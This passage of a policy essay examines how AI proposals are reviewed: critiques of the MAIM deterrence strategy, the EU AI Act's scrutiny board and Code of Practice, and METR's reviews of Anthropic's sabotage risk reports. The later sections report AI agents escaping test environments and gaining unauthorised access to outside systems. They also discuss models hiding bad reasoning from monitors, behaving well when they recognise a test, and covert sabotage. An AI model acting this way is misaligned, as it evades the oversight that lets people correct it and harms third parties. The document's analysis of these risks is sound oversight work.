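In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja partly conceded this point. If automated research turns out to be too close to superintelligence, they wrote, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines. This is close to MIRI's recommendation to draw the line at advanced chip production or at large concentrations of compute. MIRI does not object to force as such. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for countries to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated a moratorium. But an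 early red line would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, which Superintelligence Strategy had aimed to avoid.

### Whether a delay is enough

MIRI expected sabotage to slow a project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Attackers who want to destroy the hardware have to reach many machines of different makes in different places. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also reports that in tabletop exercises about AI, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted AI development. This is weak evidence because facilitators usually decide whether sabotage works in such games.

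In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic problem with the sixth premise. Stopping your own project is about as bad as having a rival wreck it, because you lose the project either way, so you might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

The large gain from winning makes this worse. Suppose a project costs C, winning is worth G, and sabotage stops the project with probability p. Leaders who care only about the average result will race if (1 − p) × G is greater than C. If winning is worth 100 times what the project costs, rivals would need a better than 99% chance of stopping it to make racing a bad bet. MIRI acknowledged that leaders who dislike risk might be deterred by a lower chance of sabotage. Rivals could also make racing less attractive by threatening targets other than AI. Strategists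 call this deterrence by punishment, and MIRI considered it far more dangerous than deterrence by denial, in which the threat is only that the project will fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja had a good case that projects are vulnerable today. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But when they answered RAND's objection about whether a delay would deter anyone, they weakened their claim from preventing a race to slowing one down. They wrote that MAIM could be useful even if a state raced anyway, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky research methods to avoid provoking an attack. They still doubted that a state would race regardless of such resistance, but they didn't explain why it would stop a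 leader who expected to gain total power.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear view of incoming missiles, certainty about who fired them, and weapons that survive a first strike. They found that AI sabotage lacks or might lack most of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja convincingly answered part of this list. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project beforehand, and sabotage can ruin a training run even if its owner never learns who did it. Their answer is weaker when the sabotage is meant as a warning. They suggested that if talks failed, early attacks could show a rival that it had crossed a line, but a government that can't identify the attacker may not know whose line it crossed, or that it crossed one at all.

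The more serious problem is that a nuclear power can deter sabotage too. Wildeford and Delaney cited the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could even refuse to be deterred, and instead promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its progress. Wildeford and Delaney did not think this obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

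Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms would change once governments understood the danger, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 too. They compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Their example of the generals also supports the critics, because a threat that keeps China from attacking the American power grid could also keep it from attacking an American data centre. This objection remains unanswered. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND commentators, also considers the threat not credible.

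### Escalation, and the alternatives

Rehman and colleagues feared that a state would attack too early because it had misjudged its rival's progress. A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, claimed that the scheme has no Nash equilibrium, the kind of stable outcome that scenario scrutiny checks for, and that its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) added that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, without the gentler steps that are supposed to give both sides time to back down.

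Hendrycks and Khoja thought most of these complaints were about racing to superintelligence. They argued that states would have reasons to attack each other's projects with or without MAIM, which at least offers agreed steps of escalation, inspections, and talks about red lines. "Superintelligence Strategy" also suggests building data centres far from cities. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM if the alternative is a secret and unrestrained race.

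Several critics proposed alternatives. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, the RAND strategists Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient to disruption. They draw on Cold War experience, when missiles that could survive an attack gave leaders less reason to fire first. MAIM implies the opposite advice, since Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

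Which advice is better depends largely on the first premise. If superintelligence brings total dominance, a project that rivals can't stop will terrify them, and making it harder to attack could provoke the war. But two well-protected industries could calm both governments if the lead is only temporary. Anyone weighing the RAND proposal still has to judge how large the winner's advantage would be.

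MIRI's researchers prefer a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Such a treaty also needs a way to detect and stop violations, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to agreements. Plan A combines the two by using the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction" to back a deal that already includes inspections.

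### What the authors changed

Superintelligence Strategy softened its proposal between versions. An early executive summary said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the version of 14 April 2025, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The new sentence is about threats instead of attacks, and it no longer treats every competing project as a target. The change appeared a month after RAND's commentary, but the commentary may not have caused it. The revision was incomplete, because the April abstract still describes rivals responding to a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. In a list of answers to common questions, the paper denies that it advocates attacks.

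*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but a TIME article by the same authors, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says they expected it to become the default as countries recognised the possibility. The second claim is easier to defend, since a threat that governments have not yet thought of can't deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja changed more in their September reply. They presented MAIM as a temporary arrangement, to last some years until countries had something they could verify better, and accepted that it could be worthwhile even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. When AI Frontiers cross-posted the essay, Khoja said that it perhaps made the case for deterrence better than the original paper had.

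### Criticism after publication as a form of review

Open criticism was quick. RAND published its commentary on 13 March 2025, eight days after the paper. The criticism also drew on different skills, since the RAND writers knew deterrence theory and MIRI's team knew how developers train and improve models. An official weighing the proposal can read both sides and see, for example, that the reply never mentions the nuclear posture review, whereas Team B's critics had to wait years for most of the records.

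The critics were not fully independent of one another. Wildeford and Delaney credit RAND's commentary with some of their points, and MIRI took its conditions for successful deterrence partly from earlier work by Mazarr, who co-wrote that commentary. An official who counted the three organisations as three separate judgements that the red lines were unclear would give too much weight to one school of thought. Not all the critics were complete outsiders either, since the paper's acknowledgements thank Rehman.

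Both critiques also left out third countries: MIRI set aside cases in which one does the deterring, and Wildeford and Delaney assumed an American leader and a Chinese rival. Hendrycks and Khoja did consider one, observing that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Such a country has little AI of its own to sabotage, so the threat of mutual sabotage barely restrains it. A sponsor might have learned of this problem earlier by assigning each reviewer a different country.

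Nobody required a reply, and Hendrycks and Khoja chose which objections to answer. Hendrycks had by then defended the idea in public for half a year, which made it harder to abandon. He also edits AI Frontiers, which his centre funds. To his credit, the magazine published Arnold's criticism before the reply, but an editor without a stake in the argument might have asked Hendrycks to address the circularity or the risk of nuclear retaliation.

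The experts who advised California's governor avoided some of these problems by publishing a draft, inviting comments and listing what they had changed. People writing a strategy paper could do the same with little extra work. They could also number their premises and ask each critic which one they reject, which would make it easy to spot a fourth complaint about red lines or a premise that critics had neglected.

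## The EU AI Act: a scrutiny board and a code drafted in rounds

Hendrycks and his co-authors could choose which critics to answer, but officials at the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, have less choice because a small board can send their work back. In December 2020, the board sent back their work on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Four years later, a code of practice under the same law was reviewed very differently. Thirteen experts wrote several drafts, and about a thousand participants commented.

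### Who sits on the board

According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, the EU institutions have agreed that the Commission will carry out an impact assessment of any proposal likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. The assessment describes the problem, compares ways of dealing with it and estimates their costs. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then checks the assessment's quality, but doesn't decide whether the law is a good idea.

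The European Commission originally gave the Board seven seats, for a chair, three Commission officials and three people on temporary contracts, and the Board still had this structure when it reviewed the AI Act. Under its rules of procedure (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2023), it now has nine seats, four of them for external members. The Commission appoints all the members, including the external ones. Seats have sometimes been slow to fill. Only six members were in post throughout 2023, according to the Board's *RSB Report 2023*.

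The department that wrote the assessment must revise and resubmit it after a negative opinion. A positive opinion allows the department to proceed, though it must still act on any remaining recommendations. The commissioners, who lead the Commission, can go ahead with a proposal even after a second negative opinion, so the Board can delay it but not block it.

The Board also advises departments while they prepare their assessments, as it did on 19 files in 2023. Early advice is easier to follow, but giving it makes the Board a slightly less independent judge of the result. Lobbyists can approach the Board too, and because it has only nine members, this takes fewer meetings than lobbying a parliament. Members of the European Parliament questioned the Board's integrity after Dansk Industri, a Danish industry association, said publicly that it had lobbied the Board over a law on corporate governance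 and had benefited from the delay that followed. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *MEPs call for transparency* reproduces their complaint.

### Two opinions on the AI Act

The Commission planned to ban a few AI practices, impose strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and leave most other uses alone. The department in charge submitted its draft assessment on 18 November 2020, and the Board discussed it on 16 December.

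The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) gave a negative opinion for three main reasons. The department had not explained how the law would fit with a separate initiative on liability for harm caused by AI. It had concentrated on the legal form of its options and said too little about their content. It had also not shown whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market.

Several of the Board's more detailed requests concerned assumptions the plan depended on. The Board asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, adapt continuously and behave unpredictably. It asked how a changing list of high-risk products could give companies legal certainty, and whether developers would build some high-risk applications outside Europe. It also asked the department to define success and choose indicators to measure it.

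The department resubmitted the assessment on 23 February 2021, ten weeks after the meeting. The Board reviewed it in writing and gave a positive opinion in March. It noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", but still found that the department had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. It told the department to fix this before consulting the rest of the Commission, but did not ask for another submission.

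| The Board's question in December 2020 | The position in March 2021 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| How will the Act fit with the liability initiative? | The Board found this clearer | The Commission withdrew its liability proposal in 2025 |
| What does each option contain, and why ban these four practices? | The Board found the options clearer | Parliament and the member states' governments added more bans |
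| Will fixed costs keep small companies out? | The Board still couldn't tell | Amendments in 2026 extended simplified duties to many mid-sized companies |
| What will public authorities have to spend? | The department estimated one to 25 staff per country and five at EU level | The EU's evaluation unit alone had 36 staff by July 2026 |

The review clearly improved the assessment, but a positive opinion did not mean that the law's benefits exceeded its costs. The department had estimated that a company would pay €6,000–7,000 at the start and €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs for each application, plus the cost of checking compliance. It did not put a figure on any of the benefits, understandably, since avoiding discrimination is hard to price. That left the Board to judge whether the argument was coherent.

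The liability initiative is an example of the limits of such a review. The Board was right to ask which problems the Act would leave to other laws, and the department answered, but neither asked what would happen if the liability law never passed.

### What the Board missed

Neither opinion mentions general-purpose models, which a developer trains once and other companies then adapt to thousands of uses. The department calculated costs per application, and it is unclear how that method would apply to a model whose developer doesn't know how its customers will use it. The whole draft depended on regulators being able to judge an AI system's risk from its intended purpose.

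The Commission's proposal of April 2021 therefore contained no rules for these models. The governments' first compromise text, that November, would mostly have excluded them from the law. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed that some high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems. Parliament added its own duties in June 2023.

Negotiators agreed that December to regulate general-purpose models, although France, Germany and Italy had recently argued for self-regulation. All developers of these models would have to provide documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, would also have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Board never examined these rules, the most important in the Act for frontier AI, because it reviews only what the Commission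 submits.

OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that could translate, write and program, about six months before the Board met. The Board could hardly have predicted ChatGPT, but a reviewer who asked how the department would handle a product with no particular purpose would have found the gap. The Board came close to this question when it asked about unpredictable systems.

It should have been easier to foresee that the high-risk rules would not be ready in time. The Act requires companies to achieve things such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and relies on European standards bodies to work out the technical details. National governments have to name authorities and the organisations that certify products. In a November 2025 memorandum, the European Commission admitted that the standards were missing and that governments were late in naming the authorities and certifiers.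 The Board had asked what the authorities would cost, but not whether they would exist in time, which is one of the basic questions that Narayanan and colleagues ask about American proposals.

The department's estimate of five EU staff also looks far too low in hindsight. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that even the 36 people in the evaluation unit faced a large task. The comparison is a little unfair because the estimate predates the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office now enforces. It still shows how quickly a cost estimate becomes outdated when legislators change the law.

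### A postponement without an impact assessment

The Commission responded to the missing standards with the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that would delay the high-risk duties until standards or other tools were available. Parliament and the governments agreed on a final text in May 2026, less than three months before many of the duties were due to apply. They moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products.

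The Commission did not write an impact assessment for these amendments, so the Board had nothing to review. In its memorandum, the Commission called the amendments technical and argued that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". It published a staff paper on the amendments' effects and estimated savings of €297–433 million.

The negotiations that followed make this argument hard to accept, because they involved several options that an assessment could have compared. The Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards, while legislators chose fixed dates. The Commission also wanted to drop the requirement that companies register a system in a public database when they judge that it is not high-risk despite being in a high-risk area. Legislators kept the requirement but reduced the information companies must provide. They also moved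 AI in machinery largely out of the Act's general framework.

It could also have examined how companies would respond to the delay. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital rights groups and its allies, points out that systems on the market before December 2027 may escape the full duties unless providers substantially modify those systems. Companies therefore have a reason to release risky systems before that date. A reviewer using Chilson's method of reading a bill for its incentives would probably have found this in an afternoon.

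The Commission relied mainly on its own internal analysis, though it also consulted outsiders. Three consultations in spring 2025 brought 718 responses, a later call for evidence brought 513, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate questionnaire. EDRi complains that officials gave too much weight to "reality check" discussions with industry and did not properly use the Advisory Forum, which the Act created to represent outside interests. The Forum held only its second meeting in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), so the Commission was proposing to amend the Act before one of its main sources of outside advice was working properly.

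EDRi opposed the Omnibus as a whole, but people with less at stake made similar criticisms of the procedure. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird noted that an omnibus bypasses the usual assessments and consultations. In *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the Jacques Delors Centre called the savings projection simplistic and one-sided because other costs might outweigh the savings.

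The Commission had a good reason to hurry, because without standards, companies would have had to meet duties in August 2026 with no agreed way to show compliance. But the consultations began in April 2025, and the Board's two rounds on the original Act had taken about four months. Even if a full assessment would have taken too long, officials could have prepared a short comparison of the possible delays.

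Other recent amendments avoided the Board in the same way. According to Regelrådet (2026), the Swedish member of RegWatchEurope, this network of national bodies that scrutinise regulation found no Commission impact assessments for the first six omnibus packages, which covered more than 50 EU laws. The European Ombudsman has investigated complaints about other proposals that the Commission treated as urgent. Civic Space Watch's *EU* reports that the Commission has since revised its own rules to include broad exemptions for urgency. If officials can avoid the Board by calling a proposal technical or urgent, the Board's power to return drafts has the least effect on the most rushed proposals, where mistakes are most likely.

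### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and the Code of Practice explains in detail how they can meet them. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) puts the number of stakeholders at nearly 1,000, including academics, developers, safety experts, civil society groups and government representatives. The AI Office organised the process.

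The experts chaired four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, how to identify and assess systemic risks, technical ways of reducing those risks, and how companies should govern themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who also reviewed the draft of California's expert report, chaired the group on technical measures. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report, and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the assessment of SB 53. Their experience was valuable to the Code, but if they all missed the same problem, it could have affected the rules in both the EU and California.

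The first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs then had about three weeks to read the comments and write the second. The Code was due in May but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties it explained took effect, though the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

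### Two provisions from draft to draft

The chairs had to decide which risks every developer of a highly capable model should assess. Their first draft named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft kept discrimination on the main list, but in the third the chairs moved it to a separate list of risks for companies to consider. The final Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

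Digital rights groups and several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the change in the third draft. They feared that companies would ignore any risk the Code made optional. The chairs had a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a small, simple system can also discriminate against job applicants. The Act's high-risk rules were meant to cover such systems. The Omnibus has since delayed those rules, so a decision that was reasonable in March 2025 now leaves a larger gap than the chairs could have expected.

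The drafts also differed on whether outsiders had to test a model. The first called for independent experts to assess risks where appropriate and left many of the details open. The second kept independent assessment as a commitment. The third made it a condition of releasing a model, unless the company could show the model was sufficiently safe. The final version requires outside evaluation, with two main exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

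Like the change Anthropic wanted in SB 1047, the second exception makes the rule more workable but also concedes something to companies. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the rule would be useless if nobody could follow it. But a company decides whom it considers qualified and how attractive an offer to make, so it can partly influence whether its search succeeds. The drafters could have reduced this problem by having the AI Office keep a list of evaluators and confirm that none was available.

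### Access, burden and the power to refuse

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that AI developers had better access to the chairs than everyone else. Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most civil society participants had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Act provides some justification for this difference, because it says that the AI Office may invite developers to help draw up a code, while civil society groups, academics and other companies "may support the process". The chairs also needed information that only developers had, such as how long a safety test takes.

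CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology firms, and the aircraft manufacturer Airbus considered the Code too complex, according to CADE's *Europe finalizes AI Code of Practice to guide compliance with AI Law*. Meta argued that parts of it went far beyond the Act. Officials replied that the Code was voluntary and not intended to create new obligations. In July 2025, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause after a group of large European companies asked for the whole Act to be delayed. Four months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus, although it left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

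It is hard to tell from the final text who influenced it. Developers probably welcomed the shorter list of risks, but so did some AI safety researchers who wanted companies to concentrate on catastrophes. A change that suits industry therefore does not prove capture, in which the people a rule is supposed to restrain gain control of it. A log showing which comments the chairs accepted, why they accepted them, and who made them would be stronger evidence.

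Because the code was voluntary, companies also had influence outside the workshops through their ability to refuse to sign. If the largest developers had refused, the chairs would have spent nine months on a document that few of its intended users adopted. A digital rights group could object just as strongly but had nothing comparable to withhold, and equal speaking time would not have changed this. The Commission could have weakened this influence by announcing early that it would inspect non-signatories more closely.

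### Signatures and the first year of enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Both still have to obey the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents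 developers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied.

Some of the requests covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluation, the provision that had changed so much between drafts. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Commenting on a rule is different from obeying it. Consultations mostly attract organisations that care about the rules, and enforcers then have to deal with the rest.

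Two incidents that summer raised the hardest questions. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public learned of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

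The chairs had anticipated this kind of failure by putting both cyberattacks and loss of control on the list of risks. But it isn't clear that the Act covers models still in testing. It exempts research, and lawyers quoted in the press think this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as failures of the risk assessment that companies must carry out.

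The Board could not have caught the conflict, because the exemption was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The people who drafted the Code had no power to change the Act. No advance reviewer was responsible for checking how the exemption, the Code and the rules for general-purpose models would work together. A tabletop exercise in which somebody played a developer's lawyer might have revealed the conflict before the AI Office had to resolve it in a real case.

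In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against them, perhaps as late as January, but the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several policy groups, members of Parliament and researchers warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

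Four months of enforcement is too short a time to judge the Code. The requests show that the AI Office is willing to use its powers, but it had not announced a fine or a formal finding against any developer. The incidents do not prove that the Code failed, because nobody knows how many other incidents its signatories prevented.

### Returning a draft or commenting on it

The Board could make the Commission's department rewrite its work, but the thousand people who commented on the Code could not make its chairs do the same. The Board also published its reasons, so anyone can compare its two opinions and see which complaint remained. Its weakness was that its seven members were generalists. They could notice that a cost figure had no source, but they were less likely to ask how a law based on intended uses would apply to a language model.

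The participants in the Code had that knowledge and several chances to use it. By comparing successive drafts, they could also notice when the chairs removed something, such as discrimination. But the people with the most time and the most to lose tend to write the most comments, and the chairs could not properly answer each of a thousand participants in three weeks.

The plan to license large training runs could use both methods. A consultation could collect objections from developers, data centre operators, outside testers and public interest groups, and the drafters could publish a reply to each serious one. A small board, with at least two members who know how developers train models, would then return the draft if a reply was missing or inadequate. If data centre operators said they could not distinguish a customer's training run from ordinary use, the drafters would have to find another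 way of detecting runs, or explain why the operators were wrong, before the bill could move forward. The board would also need the right to see later amendments, including those that ministers describe as technical.

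## Anthropic's risk reports: review by a named outside evaluator

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows one outside organisation its private evidence about a model's risks, and that organisation publishes a signed judgement. The reviewer has usually been METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. This is a narrower kind of review than the EU's Code of Practice received, but most of the thousand people who commented on the Code could not see AI developers' confidential evidence.

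### The policy and the risk reports

A company safety policy sets out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous, including which abilities it will test for, what precautions it will take and who decides whether to go ahead. A risk report applies the policy to particular models and uses evidence to argue that the remaining risk is low, or that the benefits justify it. This tests some of the assumptions behind the policy.

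Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safety, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers the threats Anthropic considered, what its models can do, its precautions and the risk that remains. Anthropic's own experts write the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate.

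Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if two conditions are both met:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0 this meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree.

Anthropic itself judges both. A report on a very dangerous model needs no outside review if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it, even if its argument is weak. This is presumably because anyone can then check the report, but ordinary readers can't question Anthropic's staff.

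When a review is required, the reviewer receives an almost complete report within a week of Anthropic's board receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report, so the reviewer can criticise the decision but is too late to inform it. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board sees the report.

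Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since. From April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, could request an outside review even if the two conditions were not met. The Trust also has to approve the reviewers. A July revision weakened scrutiny within the company. Anthropic had promised to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much. It now promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the others.

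### METR's three reviews

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's documents between August 2025 and May 2026. The two reviews in 2026 went beyond what the policy required, because Anthropic did not consider Claude Opus 4.6 highly capable.

| Document | From start of review to publication | METR's main objection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | The model might hide bad motives without writing them down | METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 |
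| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | The model might behave well because it recognises a test | A revision resolved two significant issues and six minor ones |
| Section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | A small staff survey could not support the conclusion | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey |

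Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for future obligations. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research or tampering with the training of future models.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, and samples of its test data. Anthropic asked them to comment publicly on the report's argument and on whether the redactions were reasonable. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

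The checklist led to the most useful finding. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide such reasoning. Anthropic first answered that its training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the models. METR asked for details, which someone reading only the public text would have had little reason to do. Anthropic then investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

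METR was better able to assess Anthropic's reasoning than to check whether its answers were true. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

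METR read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and judged the redactions by their extent, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether the missing material affected its disagreements with Anthropic. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised some of what it had removed from the pilot report. METR considered all five redactions in the second report reasonable overall, although it thought Anthropic could safely publish part of one.

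### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in every review, but its objections to the reasoning became more serious. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 had missed, which suggested there might be more. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out covert sabotage. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in other experiments.

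The third document argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

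Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) noted in its summary that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 out of 16. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it didn't prompt anyone who had underestimated the model to reconsider.

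METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. They agreed because of METR's own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. In March, METR had also said that weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident.

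This is a sensible way to judge a model that is already on sale, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release the next one. If that model is dangerous, public use may reveal the danger through a disaster. METR's agreement is therefore weak support for how Anthropic makes decisions before release.

METR's ratings can hide this distinction, and a reader who looked only for the word "agree" would think the argument was much stronger than METR found it. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the report's main conclusion, and none of the three reviews contains a critical issue. But METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and might have rated some issues critical if Anthropic couldn't provide it.

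The survey is also relevant to when outside review is compulsory. Anthropic must decide whether a model can speed up AI research enough to count as highly capable, and it used the survey to answer a similar question. If its evidence is too weak to show that a model has crossed the threshold, the policy won't require the outside review that could reveal the mistake. The Trust's new power to request a review partly remedies this, but only if the trustees suspect that something is wrong.

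METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of both 2026 documents, so outsiders can see which objections Anthropic addressed. This is much harder to see for the EU's Code. Most of the recorded changes clarified claims and expanded explanations. METR was also encouraged by Anthropic's plans to put less pressure on the written reasoning of future models, but its reviews record no case of Anthropic delaying or withdrawing a model in response to METR's reviews.

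### The dropped pledge to pause

METR reviewed arguments Anthropic made under its policies, not the policies themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with narrower promises. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, but only while it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

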